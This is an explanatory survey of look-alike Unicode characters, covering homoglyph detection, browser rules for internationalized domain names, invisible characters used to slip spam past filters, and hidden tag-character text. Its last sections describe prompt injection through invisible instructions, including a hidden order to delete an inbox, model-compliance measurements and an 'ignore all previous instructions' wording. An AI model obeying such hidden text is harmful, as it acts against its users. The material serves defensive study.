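| Source of homoglyphs | Look-alike names found |
|---|---|
| Unicode's table | 436 |
| ShamFinder's list | 3,110 |
| Both together | 3,280 |

ShamFinder's list thus added 2,844 names that the table missed, and the table added 170 that ShamFinder missed. The study gives no false-alarm rate, but some matches are ordinary words. The ten most frequently looked-up matches include döviz.com and perú.com, which correctly spell the Turkish word for foreign currency and the Spanish name of Peru.

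False alarms are hard to avoid at this scale because 52,457 characters form about 1.38 billion possible pairs. A detector that wrongly accepted one pair in a million would add nearly 1,400 false pairs, more than a tenth the length of ShamFinder's list.

### Detectors that learn similarity

Neural networks can replace the pixel count with a measure that ignores small shifts and changes in line thickness. In their 2021 paper, Boucher and colleagues tried VGG16, an image network trained to recognise objects in photographs. It converted every glyph in Unifont into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped the glyphs whose numbers were close together. With well-chosen settings, the groups resembled Unicode's own data. The researchers still used Unicode's mappings so that others could reproduce their attacks. They gave no count of misses or false alarms for the clusters. Clustering also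 brings back the yes-or-no problem, because a glyph is either in a group or outside it.

A Siamese network consists of two copies of the same network, with identical weights, that each process one image. The distance between their outputs measures how different the images are. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs for pairs labeled "alike" closer together and move the outputs for other pairs apart. The images may show single characters or whole words. A network that compares whole words can learn that "modern" looks like "modem", whereas ShamFinder compares only names of equal length, letter by letter.

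If the labels for such a model come from Unicode's table, the model learns from the table's doubtful pairs and may treat missing pairs as examples of characters that look different. Testing against the same table has a similar flaw, since a real homoglyph missing from the table counts as a false alarm. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* had this problem with its 8,452 new predictions, because Unicode's data could not show how many were right.

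Picture-based methods also miss things that the skeleton procedure handles easily. A character-by-character comparison has no rule for invisible characters, which have no shape to compare, and it ignores reordering. Some look-alikes escape both approaches. In Tamil, the sequence for the word "shri" can begin with either of two letters, and on some common platforms the two sequences look identical. The letters look different on their own, so comparing single characters doesn't reveal the similarity. Unicode's table can't record the pair either, because each entry starts from one character and only the sequences look alike.

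### Gaps in the table and the changes of 2026

The confusables table had about 6,565 mappings before version 18, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Outsiders have repeatedly found omissions. A 2022 submission to the Consortium, *Response to PRI 451*, compared the table with domain name rules from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. For those rules, panels of local experts and users had decided which characters were too similar to coexist, and some of the pairs they identified were missing from the table.

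In 2026, Wood looked for further gaps among 23,317 letters and numbers outside the table. He compared the 12,555 for which he had fonts with the 26 lowercase Latin letters and ten digits. He found 793 pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.7, including 21 that scored at least 0.95. Nearly half involved characters that resemble l, i or j, because many scripts contain a plain vertical stroke. Others were less predictable, such as a Javanese zero that resembles o and a Gothic letter that resembles x.

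The Consortium's focus on characters it recommends for identifiers explains the gap better than Wood's account, which blames the table's origin in compatibility mappings. The Consortium says those mappings were only one of the table's sources. Gothic and Javanese are not among its recommended scripts, so a site that follows the recommendations rejects their letters without needing an entry in the table. A spam filter or translation service can't reject them this way, because it has to accept ordinary text in any script.

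Version 18 brought the largest recent changes to the data. The technical committee's announcement, *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* (Constable, 2026), describes "significant revisions". According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* notes, the editors deleted many lines that the procedure could never reach because NFD always splits the characters they cover. The editors also worked through part of a large backlog of corrections and additions from the public. The procedure hardly changed. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) mentions only a clarified term and the removal of some outdated text.

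The committee's November list of additions includes nine groups of similar Chinese characters for a future version and a section on the data's "Scope and Non-Goals" for version 19. In an earlier edition of the standard, the Unicode Consortium said it was not trying to collect data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings, which people disguise to get past a spam filter or a similar automatic check. Developers who use the table to protect such a filter are relying on data gathered mainly to protect names.

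## Look-alike domain names and what browsers display

Much of the work on confusable characters aims to protect domain names. After clicking a link in a message, a person can often check whose site has opened only by looking at the address bar. Browsers therefore must decide which names to show as written and which to show in a less readable but unambiguous form.

### How Punycode stores other alphabets in ASCII

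The domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites, works with ASCII letters, digits and hyphens. An internationalized domain name, or IDN, contains other characters as well. Before looking one up, the browser converts each label (a part between the dots) that has non-ASCII characters into an ASCII spelling called Punycode, which begins with xn--. *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes xn--bb-eka.at.

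Punycode records which non-ASCII characters belong in a name and where they go. For example, "apple" with a Cyrillic а at the front becomes xn--pple-43d. The ASCII letters follow the xn-- prefix in their original order, then a hyphen and a code for the missing letter. Here 43d stands for 4,720. The four letters of "pple" leave five places where another letter could go, so the decoder divides 4,720 by five, which gives 944 with a remainder of 0. Adding 944 to 128, the first value beyond ASCII, gives 1,072 (430 in hexadecimal), the code point for Cyrillic а. The remainder of 0 stands for the first of the five places.

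This name and apple.com have different ASCII spellings, so the directory always distinguishes them. A user can confuse them only when the browser turns the Punycode back into letters.

### From microsoft.com to apple.com

In 2002 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described the problem in *The Homograph Attack*, a short article in Communications of the ACM. To show that the attack was practical, they had registered a version of microsoft.com with some Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic ones. Registration of internationalized names had already begun on a trial basis, although the standard for them did not come out until 2003.

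Browsers later began to catch this kind of name by showing the Punycode for any label that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters. This works because hardly any legitimate name needs both alphabets in one label.

Zheng (2017), in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, demonstrated a gap in the browsers' check for mixed scripts. He registered xn--80ak6aa92e.com, which decodes to аррӏе.com. All five letters of the name are Cyrillic, including the fourth, ӏ, which several languages of the Caucasus use, so the name passed the check. Chrome and Firefox displayed what looked like apple.com, and Zheng could see no difference from the real address in their fonts. The padlock didn't expose the fake either, because an ordinary certificate shows that the connection goes to the domain in the address bar, not that Apple owns it.

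He reported the problem to both browsers' developers on 20 January 2017. Chrome's developers changed their code in March and released the fix in version 58. Firefox's developers decided that the registries, the organisations that run domain endings such as .com, should solve the problem.

### Chrome's rules in order

Chrome's current policy has thirteen steps. It examines each label separately and shows Punycode if any test fails.

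| Step | Chrome shows Punycode if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The label doesn't convert to valid Unicode text | A label that starts with a combining accent |
| 3–4 | A character is outside Unicode's approved set for identifiers, or on Chrome's own banned list | The Gothic letter that resembles x |
| 5 | The label mixes scripts in a forbidden way | pаypаl.com with Cyrillic а; the 2002 imitation of microsoft.com |
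| 6 | It mixes number systems | An 8 beside the Bengali four, ৪ |
| 7 | It contains invisible characters | The same accent twice on one letter |
| 8 | A character appears outside its normal use | The Catalan middle dot anywhere but between two l's |
| 9 | It fails Unicode's test for mixed-script confusables | A permitted mixture that resembles a name in one script |
| 10 | Every letter belongs to a set of look-alikes from one script, and the domain ending doesn't suit that script | аррӏе.com |
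| 11 | It contains only digits and characters that resemble digits | 1з3 with Cyrillic з |
| 12 | It matches a pattern that Chrome's developers consider dangerous | The document names none |
| 13 | Without its accents, the name has the same skeleton as a popular domain | googlé.com |

Step 5 follows Unicode's "Highly Restrictive" level and adds one restriction, allowing only the 26 unaccented Latin letters beside Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. The Japanese word Tシャツ passes because its only Latin letter is an unaccented T.

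Step 10 addresses the attack Zheng demonstrated. It also catches са.com, which imitates the domain of the software firm CA Technologies entirely in Cyrillic. Krebs on Security (2018) publicised that name a year after Zheng's demonstration. According to a Firefox developer's description at the time, the test first covered 22 Cyrillic letters and applied under every ASCII ending, so аррӏе.ru would also have appeared as Punycode. The current document exempts .ru, .ua and other endings with many Cyrillic names.

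Step 13 removes the accents that the standard skeleton keeps, so it catches names such as "facébook". But it protects only the popular sites on Chrome's list. DomainTools gives the example of farsıghtsecurity.com, which uses a dotless Turkish ı to imitate a security company's domain. That company may be too small to be on the list.

Permitted script mixtures can also mislead readers. Netcraft's *Down the Hiragana Hole* describes a campaign that used the Japanese character ん, which resembles a slash followed by an n. An address could begin with a familiar name and .com, continue with ん where the reader expects a slash, and end with the attacker's own domain. Step 5 allows Latin letters beside Japanese ones, and Chrome displayed the character as written.

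### The full-page warning

Showing Punycode changes only the text in the address bar, which many people don't read. Chrome therefore has a separate check that can stop a page from loading and ask whether the user meant another site. The browser skips the warning in five cases:

1. The address doesn't use http or https.
2. The address redirects safely to the site it resembles.
3. The user already visits the site often enough for Chrome to give it at least a medium "engagement" score.
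4. The site is on Chrome's own list of popular domains.
5. The user has already dismissed the warning for that site in the same tab.

Otherwise, Chrome compares the name's skeleton with those of the 500 most popular domains and of sites the user has recently visited, and blocks the page if one matches. The comparison runs on the user's computer. Two people can get different results from the same link because their browsing histories differ. For example, an employee who uses a small company's site every day has protection against its look-alikes that a first-time visitor lacks.

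The warning can also block legitimate sites. If a company owns both example.com and éxample.com, Chrome may block the accented one. Chromium advises such owners to redirect the spare domain to the main one.

### How Firefox and Safari differ

According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, until 2012 Firefox kept a list of domain endings whose registries had satisfied Mozilla that they prevented look-alikes. It showed every name under those endings as written and every other IDN as Punycode. This gave good protection, but IDNs didn't display properly under any ending whose registry had not applied or had not met the standard. ICANN was also about to approve a large number of new endings, more than Mozilla wanted to vet.

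In 2012 Mozilla added a script-mixing test for domain endings that were not on the list, but kept the list. Mozilla later received a report of an imitation of addons.mozilla.org that mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters. Firefox displayed it as written because .org was on the list, but showed Punycode for the same name under .ru.

Mozilla acknowledged in its 2012 policy that all-Cyrillic imitations would get past its rules. It has since tightened those rules in other ways. Firefox 110 stopped displaying a combining dot above i, j or k, after someone registered an imitation of baidu.to with an extra dot on the i. Debian's copy of the Firefox source file *nsIDNService.cpp* lists Chinese and Japanese characters that could be mistaken for a slash. By November 2026, Browser.lol, a commercial site that compares browsers, listed Firefox as showing Punycode for all-Cyrillic look-alikes under .com, which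 would close the gap that Zheng found.

Safari is stricter. According to Punycoder, an unofficial guide, Apple keeps a list of scripts it considers safe to display, and it leaves out Cyrillic, Greek and Cherokee because they contain so many Latin look-alikes. Safari shows names in those scripts as Punycode unless the domain ending matches the script, so it showed Zheng's domain as Punycode.

The policies give different results even for names that don't imitate other names. Every letter in сахар, the Russian word for sugar, has a Latin look-alike, but some letters in пример, the word for "example", do not.

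| Name | Chrome | Firefox under the 2012 rules | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| pаypаl.com, Latin and Cyrillic | Punycode | Punycode | Punycode |
| аррӏе.com, all Cyrillic | Punycode | As written | Punycode |
| сахар.com, "sugar" | Punycode | As written | Punycode |
| пример.com, "example" | As written | As written | Punycode |

### Who bears the cost of a strict rule

Chrome displays сахар.com (Russian for "sugar") as xn--80aa2cbv.com, even if the domain belongs to a Russian sugar merchant. Firefox's developers argued for months in 2017 about whether that was acceptable, in Mozilla's bug report *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*.

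Gervase Markham, who was responsible for the policy, thought browsers should not garble Cyrillic names because they resembled Latin ones. He asked how English speakers would feel if Russians had invented the internet and browsers garbled Latin names that resembled Cyrillic ones. Some registries already made sure that a name and its look-alike had the same owner, and he saw no reason to penalise their customers because other registries did not. He also said he had never seen anyone lose anything of value to an all-Cyrillic imitation, and he thought phishers made enough money without the trick.

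His opponents answered that people need to be able to tell which site they are on, and that a browser should protect its users no matter who caused the problem. One compared the situation to certificates, where browsers stop trusting an issuer that makes serious mistakes instead of waiting for it to improve.

Several people suggested, as a compromise, that browsers display Cyrillic names only to users who read Cyrillic. Microsoft's browsers did something similar. But many people run an English-language system and read Russian, or share a computer with someone who does, so the owner of a Cyrillic name could not know which customers would see it in Cyrillic. Russian readers could also still be fooled, since the two versions of "apple" look the same even to someone who knows the alphabet.

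Punycode also creates a security problem. In a later discussion of accented letters, Mozilla's *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*, the developer Daniel Veditz pointed out that Punycode names all tend to look the same. A customer who could spot a misspelling of сахар has little chance of spotting one in xn--80aa2cbv. Punycode is a useful warning for people who read only Latin letters, but it removes the information that readers of other scripts would use to recognise a fake.

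The figures support a narrow rule like Chrome's. Jungshik Shin, the Chromium developer who wrote it, told the Firefox team that it affected about 2,800 of roughly one million IDNs under .com, or 0.3%, and some of those were probably imitations themselves. Safari's rule affects every Cyrillic name under .com. Markham's objection on principle still applies, because Chrome has no matching rule for Latin names that resemble Cyrillic ones. But Chrome's rule does so little harm to legitimate owners that the 2012 Firefox policy, which left .com users with no protection from these names in the address bar, is hard to defend on practical grounds.

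Accented Latin letters present the same choice on a much larger scale. Turkish needs ı, and blocking it would spoil many ordinary Turkish names. Veditz thought Chrome's comparison with popular domains was the best practical answer, because it affects only names that resemble a well-known site's.

### What registries can and cannot prevent

Registries have an advantage over browsers because they can compare each requested name with every existing name under the same ending, while a browser handles one name at a time. A registry can then refuse a look-alike or reserve it for the owner of the original.

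A registry doesn't always block look-alike names. In 2020 a researcher named Hamilton reported that he could register confusable names under .com and .net. The apple demonstration three years earlier had also used a .com name. After getting ICANN's approval, Verisign, which runs both endings, changed its systems to prevent the kinds of registrations Hamilton had described (The Register, 2020). During the Firefox debate, one participant noted that ICANN's draft guidelines said registries "may" block whole-script look-alikes, and wanted the word changed to "must".

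Even perfect checks by registries would not stop every look-alike. The owner of a domain can create any number of labels in front of it without asking the registry, which is how the Japanese slash trick could put a familiar name at the start of an address. Someone running a hostile Wi-Fi network can also direct visitors to a look-alike that nobody has registered, because the network answers their DNS queries. The browser may have a stored rule that requires an encrypted connection to the real apple.com, but that rule does not cover the imitation.

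### How many look-alikes people have registered

Counts of look-alike names depend heavily on what counts as a match and how many targets the researchers consider.

| Count | Sample | Method | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium developers, 2017 | About 1 million IDNs under .com | Every letter belongs to a set of 22 Cyrillic look-alikes | About 2,800 |
| Suzuki and colleagues, 2019 | 955,512 IDNs under .com | Character lists, compared with 10,000 popular .com sites | 3,280 |
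| Barnett, 2023 | About 1.3 million IDNs under 470 endings | Visual similarity to the main sites of the ten most valuable brands | 388 |
| Have I Been Squatted, 2026 | The list of registered .com names | Pairs of an IDN and an ASCII name that look alike | 161,894 pairs |

Barnett (2023) used the lists of registered names that registries share through ICANN. The sample included 506,000 Chinese names, 136,000 Korean and 113,000 German, so the great majority were not imitations of English brands. The 388 matches make up 0.03% of the sample, compared with 0.34% for Suzuki and colleagues, but Barnett found far more matches per target, having searched for imitations of only ten targets while Suzuki and colleagues covered 10,000.

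Have I Been Squatted, a service that looks for imitations of its customers' domains, reports a much larger count because it includes pairs in which neither name is famous. Many of these pairs are probably an ordinary word with and without its accents.

None of these figures is a count of attacks. A look-alike may belong to the brand itself, to a speculator or to a business whose name happens to match. The researchers at Have I Been Squatted say that similarity does not show malicious intent. Estimating the malicious share would require examining what each site does, ideally over time, since an attacker may leave a name unused for months.

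Netcraft's researchers found firmer evidence of abuse in a campaign that used the ん trick in 600 domains. Most of the domains targeted cryptocurrency users, and many imitated browser extensions. The campaign shows that criminals do use Unicode look-alikes, though Markham's remark was only about all-Cyrillic names. Criminals can also imitate names without them. When Microsoft won a court order against "homoglyph" domains in 2021, Identity Digital's *What are homoglyph domains?* (2021) illustrated the term with MICR0S0FT.COM, which replaces the letter O with zeros and would pass every IDN rule because it is plain ASCII.

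### Two letters that passed Chrome's checks in October 2026

Researchers keep finding gaps in browsers' rules. *Revised Homograph Attacks* (Horesh, 2020) describes ways around several browsers' policies, and Horesh had to revise the steps because Chrome changed its rules while he was writing. In October 2026, two researchers at Have I Been Squatted showed that the letters ө and ƙ could still get past browser checks.

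Antipov (2026), in *Кириллическая «ө» и хаусанская «ƙ» научили фишеров обманывать Chrome и Edge*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that researchers registered 20 demonstration names resembling those of Apple, Okta, Nike, SpaceX and others. The names included аррӏө.com and oƙta.com, which Chrome 154 and Microsoft's Edge displayed as written.

The first name is Zheng's with the last letter changed to Cyrillic ө, a barred o, which was missing from Chrome's set of look-alikes. Step 10 flags a name only if every letter is in the set, so one missing letter is enough for a name to pass. Step 10 doesn't apply to the second name because the label is entirely Latin, including ƙ, a letter that Hausa uses.

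Both names should then have reached step 13, which compares a name's skeleton with those of about 8,500 popular sites. But the skeleton of ƙ keeps the hook as a separate mark, and the skeleton of ө keeps the bar, so neither name matched. Even without the bar, the Apple imitation would not have matched, because it would have an o where "apple" has an e.

The full-page warning covered only some of the names. According to Antipov, it covers exact matches and names that differ by one substitution or a swap of neighbouring letters, with less protection for short names. A user who had never visited the real okta.com could open the imitation without any warning.

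These names are less certain to deceive people than Zheng's. Tom's Hardware's *Typo-squatting attacks with major domains are still viable* points out that аррӏө.com is not identical to apple.com, and a careful reader may well notice the bar or the hook. The researchers had not confirmed any mass abuse of the method. Antipov reports no response from Google.

Adding ө to the set in step 10 would do little harm. Languages such as Mongolian and Kazakh use the letter, but the rule would affect only names in which every other letter was also a look-alike. The hook on ƙ is harder to handle, because Hausa readers treat ƙ and k as different letters. Stripping hooks only for the comparison with popular sites would limit the harm to names that resemble one of those sites.

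Gmail displayed the sender's domain as written for all 20 names, while Outlook's web version showed Punycode. The researchers didn't test whether spam filters would have stopped the messages. Among other measures, they recommend passkeys, a form of login that the device ties to the genuine domain, so a passkey for okta.com won't work on oƙta.com. Password managers give similar protection because they don't fill in a password on the wrong domain, though users can still copy it across by hand.

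### BeyondGlyph and the limits of checking letters

A poster at a 2026 security conference argues that browsers have concentrated too much on single letters. Miao, Li and colleagues, in *BEYONDGLYPH*, describe five other ways to make a domain look like a different one:

- a character that resembles a full stop, so that one label looks like two
- ASCII sequences that resemble a letter, such as rn for m
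- invisible controls, including ones that reverse the displayed order
- domain endings in right-to-left scripts, which can change where ".com" appears in the address
- names such as xn--google.com, where the brand appears inside the Punycode itself

The last of these turns the usual defence to the attacker's advantage. Showing the Punycode puts the word "google" in the address bar.

The researchers tested 26 browsers, 12 social apps and 13 language models that can retrieve web pages. They report that every browser, nine of the apps and all 13 models were vulnerable to at least one variant. These counts are high largely because the researchers considered a system vulnerable if it opened the deceptive address, or fetched its content, without an explicit warning. All 26 browsers failed this test when given a site whose name has rn in place of m. Such a name is valid ASCII, so no IDN rule applies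 and there is no Punycode to show. The result for right-to-left endings, which worked in 21 browsers, is more informative because it concerns how browsers lay out the address.

For the language models, the criterion is an even weaker measure of deception. A program can fetch a page using the stored characters of its address without being fooled by their shapes. The danger is that the model may present the page's content as if it came from the imitated site. Testing for this would require checking which site the model named as its source, and comparing the result with that for an unfamiliar address that imitated no other site. The poster reports neither. It recommends checking addresses before the model's software fetches them, since retraining the model would not change how that software works.

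Its survey of subdomain services is easier to interpret. These services let customers create a name in front of a domain that the service owns, often for free. Miao and colleagues examined 34 of them and found that 29 did not check the customer's chosen name at all. An attacker who uses one of those never has to satisfy a registry's rules, so the browser is the first to check the name.

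## Invisible characters in email, text messages and model input

Some senders of phishing messages put invisible characters inside the words or links that spam filters check, so that the filters no longer recognise them. Since 2024, security researchers have also used invisible characters to write whole sentences that a language model can read but a person cannot see.

### What the characters are for

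Software accepts these characters because they have ordinary uses.

| Family | Code points | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks where a line may break, for instance between words in Khmer, which people write without visible spaces |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner | U+200C, U+200D | Separate or connect letters in Persian, Sinhala and other scripts; the joiner also combines emojis |
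| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Marks where a long word may break, and shows as a hyphen only if it does |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choose a form of the preceding character, such as a red emoji heart or a plain black one |
| Tag characters | U+E0000–U+E007F | Spell out the region in a few flag emojis |

Emojis use several of these families. For example, a woman emoji, a zero-width joiner and a rocket emoji, stored in that order, appear as one woman astronaut emoji.

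The tag characters are an invisible copy of printable ASCII, with a counterpart for each letter, digit and punctuation mark. Unicode created them to label the language of a text and later abandoned that use. According to the Amazon Web Services post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, they now help form the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. The Welsh flag is a black flag followed by the tag versions of the letters "gbwls" and a closing tag. A program that doesn't support the sequence typically shows only the black flag.

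### Split words and hidden text

Security writers use the name "ASCII smuggling" for hiding text with tag characters, but they sometimes also apply it to word splitting, a simpler trick. In word splitting, a sender puts an invisible character inside a word such as "funding", so a program searching for the word doesn't find it. The character carries no message, and almost any invisible character would work. Hidden text, by contrast, is a run of invisible characters that spells out something for a machine to read.

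Word splitting works when software cannot interpret the extra character, whereas hidden text requires software that can interpret the invisible characters. A system's vulnerability to one attack is therefore not evidence that it is vulnerable to the other. A filter that deletes the characters before the software processes the text stops both.

### The phishing links of 2018

Spammers split words with invisible characters long before language models were in common use. *An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing* (Kopriva, 2025) traces soft hyphens in malicious messages back to at least 2010. In 2021, researchers used zero-width characters to attack commercial translation and moderation services.

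In November 2018 Avanan, an email security company, found attackers splitting web addresses instead of words. Microsoft's Office 365 normally checked each link in an email against a list of known malicious sites. For customers who paid for extra protection, it also replaced the link with one that Microsoft could check again when the user clicked. The attackers put zero-width non-joiners into the address in the email's underlying code, so Office 365 did not recognise it as an address and ran neither check. The recipient saw a normal link, which led to a fake Chase Bank page that collected passwords.

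Avanan reported the problem on 10 November, and Microsoft had fixed it by 9 January. Avanan saw attempts against more than 90% of its Office 365 customers. This figure shows how widely attackers tried the method, but not how many people lost a password. Avanan also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sold a filter that caught what Microsoft's missed. The flaw was still serious, because a filter can't check the reputation of an address it hasn't found.

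Attackers still use old methods. In January 2025, Kopriva received a phishing email with zero-width joiners in its title and soft hyphens throughout the text. He suggests that Outlook users move suspicious messages to the Junk folder, where Outlook removes most formatting and shows each link's true target. This doesn't reveal the invisible characters, but a link's address may show that the message is fraudulent.

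### The tag-character campaign of 2026

Microsoft (2026) found a much larger case of word splitting while looking for hidden text. Its researchers had written a rule that searched incoming email for tag characters, to catch instructions meant for AI assistants. The first version kept flagging messages that contained the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji. After they excluded these, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems and people testing the technique.

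On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages, and the next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The researchers opened a sample and found no hidden instructions. The messages offered business loans and lines of credit, and the senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". The extra character defeats a literal search for the word and can also break up a token that a spam classifier has learned to associate with fraud.

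The senders were active on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends. Weekday volumes were between 1 million and 2.37 million messages at first, fell by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft gives two different dates for the peak, 11 and 26 February. Both may be right, because the chart with the earlier date covers only about a week on either side of the start.

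More than 99% of the messages triggered defences that did not depend on spotting the tag characters. These included checks on the sender's identity, checks on the reputation of the sender and the links, and machine-learning classifiers. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and read the visible words from it, so hidden characters do not affect what it reads.

TNW concludes that the evasion failed, which is broadly fair for Microsoft's customers. But Microsoft doesn't report how often it caught the same messages without tag characters, so we can't tell whether the characters helped a few more get through. Even a small effect could still matter, because one per cent of the busiest day's volume would be 23,700 messages. The result is also weak evidence of how a simpler keyword filter would perform.

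The senders also benefited from relaying their mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform that gave it a good reputation. The company told Microsoft that invisible characters do not change its own moderation verdict on a message. But the platform relayed more than a million of these messages on some days, so if the claim was already true in February, the company would have let the plain versions through as well.

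Using tag characters may have made the campaign easier to catch. Hardly any ordinary email contains them apart from the three flags, so Microsoft recommends treating them as a strong sign of abuse. A filter cannot treat zero-width non-joiners the same way without marking a lot of Persian text as suspicious. The wider campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they dropped them, which suggests that the senders did not depend on these characters.

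### Spam detectors for text messages

Microsoft's filter could use many kinds of evidence besides the words. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* examines detectors that have little else to use. The researchers tested seven spam models that anyone can download, three phone apps, and seven detectors they had trained themselves. They sent messages to the apps from a newly registered number, so the filters had no sender history to use.

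In the delivery check described earlier, invisible characters arrived intact. But the researchers sent only batches of ten messages from one SIM card in one country, and other networks may clean messages differently. Reordering failed because the messaging app corrupted the direction control while the sender composed the message.

The table shows the share of spam that selected detectors still caught. For comparison, it includes messages in which the researchers put an ordinary, visible space inside certain words.

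| Detector | Unaltered spam | Visible space inside words | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% |
| maria_distilbert (downloaded) | 97.7% | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| maria_roberta (downloaded) | 99.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% |
| BERT (researchers' own) | 99.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
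| Random forest (researchers' own) | 61.7% | 12.8% | 7.1% |

All three apps missed more than half of the spam containing invisible characters. Visible spaces reduced detection nearly as much, so the main advantage of invisible characters is that the recipient doesn't notice them.

Six of the seven downloaded models lost between 3 and 23 percentage points, while maria_roberta fell to 17.6%. The study doesn't explain the difference, but the tokenizers probably account for much of it. BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, normally comes with a tokenizer that deletes zero-width characters before it splits the text. RoBERTa, a later variant, uses a byte-level tokenizer that keeps them. Tokenizers cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the BERT models still lost about 20 points.

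The starting figure for maria_roberta is also doubtful. In the study's larger test, the model caught only 68% of 5,000 spam messages. It correctly passed 99.7% of legitimate messages, so the two scores may have been mixed up. A fall from 68% to 17.6% would still be large.

Three of the researchers' own detectors, including the random forest, classify a message by which known words it contains. Each caught exactly the same share of spam whether the words were altered with invisible characters, homoglyphs or reordering. This is expected because an altered word is missing from the list of known words, whichever method was used.

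The researchers retrained BERT on altered spam, which raised its score on homoglyphs from 41.3% to 99.5% but made no real difference for invisible characters, which BERT already handled well. They also combined several of their own detectors and treated a message as spam if any one of them flagged it. Three detectors together caught 96.2% of the spam with invisible characters. Seven caught the same share but wrongly flagged 11.36% of legitimate messages, compared with 2.86% for three.

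Those error rates matter more when spam is rare. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are spam, the three detectors would flag nearly all of the 50 and about 27 legitimate messages. Using all seven detectors would catch no more spam that uses this attack, but would flag about 108 legitimate messages, more than twice the number of spam messages caught.

### Hidden text that language models read

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* points to a January 2024 post by Riley Goodside, who studies how models respond to unusual input. Goodside pasted text containing invisible tag characters into a chatbot, and the chatbot followed the instructions those characters spelled out. A tokenizer that can represent any character will pass tag characters on to the model, and a model can learn from its training data which letters they stand for.

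Hidden text makes prompt injection harder to notice. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. AWS gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A message looks harmless on the screen but contains an instruction, written in invisible tag characters, to delete the whole inbox. An assistant with permission to delete mail might follow it.

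An attacker can also write such instructions in plain view and hope that nobody reads closely. Hiding them matters most where a person is supposed to check the text first. Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, warned about websites where people share prompts. A user could read a prompt carefully, find nothing wrong and paste hidden instructions into their own chat.

### The Reverse CAPTCHA tests

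*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow hidden text. The title refers to the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, because here the program can read something that a person can't. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to reply with a specific wrong answer. Some versions hid the instruction in tag characters and others in zero-width characters. A model counted as following the instruction only if its reply contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

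Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 graded replies. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, either gave no hint about the hidden text, named the characters involved, or explained in full how to decode them.

| Model | Followed hidden text without the tool | With the tool |
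|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising them directly. But these averages overstate the danger from an ordinary email or web page. In three quarters of the test conditions with hidden text, the system prompt included a hint about the hidden characters, and someone who controls only an email can't change that prompt. With no hint, the models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and 0% to 11% of the time with it.

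The upper end of that range would be a concern for an assistant that handles mail unattended, because an attacker can send many messages. But the instruction in these tests was to give a wrong trivia answer, and a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to delete an inbox.

The two companies' models also differed in which kind of character they followed more often. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters but almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and between 48% and 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently, but did not examine the tokenizers.

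Another possibility is that OpenAI's service removes tag characters before the model receives the text. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, a post on a security research blog, mentions that a few vendors had introduced fixes at that level. This would explain why neither the tool nor full decoding instructions helped GPT-5.2, since there would have been no tag characters left to decode. A simple test would be to send the model a tag character and ask it to report the code point.

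Graves also tried an aggressive wording that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed it less often than the neutral wording (23.9% against 32.0%), but Claude Sonnet 4 followed it more often (59.6% against 43.7%). Sonnet's increase could be due to extra help with decoding, because the aggressive wording always came with full decoding instructions, while the neutral average includes tests with no hint.

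### How vendors have responded

Companies disagree about whether hidden text is a security flaw in their products. In 2025 FireTail, which sells security tools for AI systems, tested six assistants with tag characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude resisted. According to Cyber Security News, the three that resisted appeared to remove the tag characters. That would reconcile FireTail's result for Claude with Graves's, because Graves sent text through the developers' programming interfaces rather than the chat apps.

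One of FireTail's examples used a calendar invitation. According to vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the victim sees an ordinary title such as "Meeting", but Gemini reads the hidden text as part of the event when it tells them about their day. FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025. Google replied that it was not a security bug and "can only result in social engineering", meaning the attack works only by deceiving a person.

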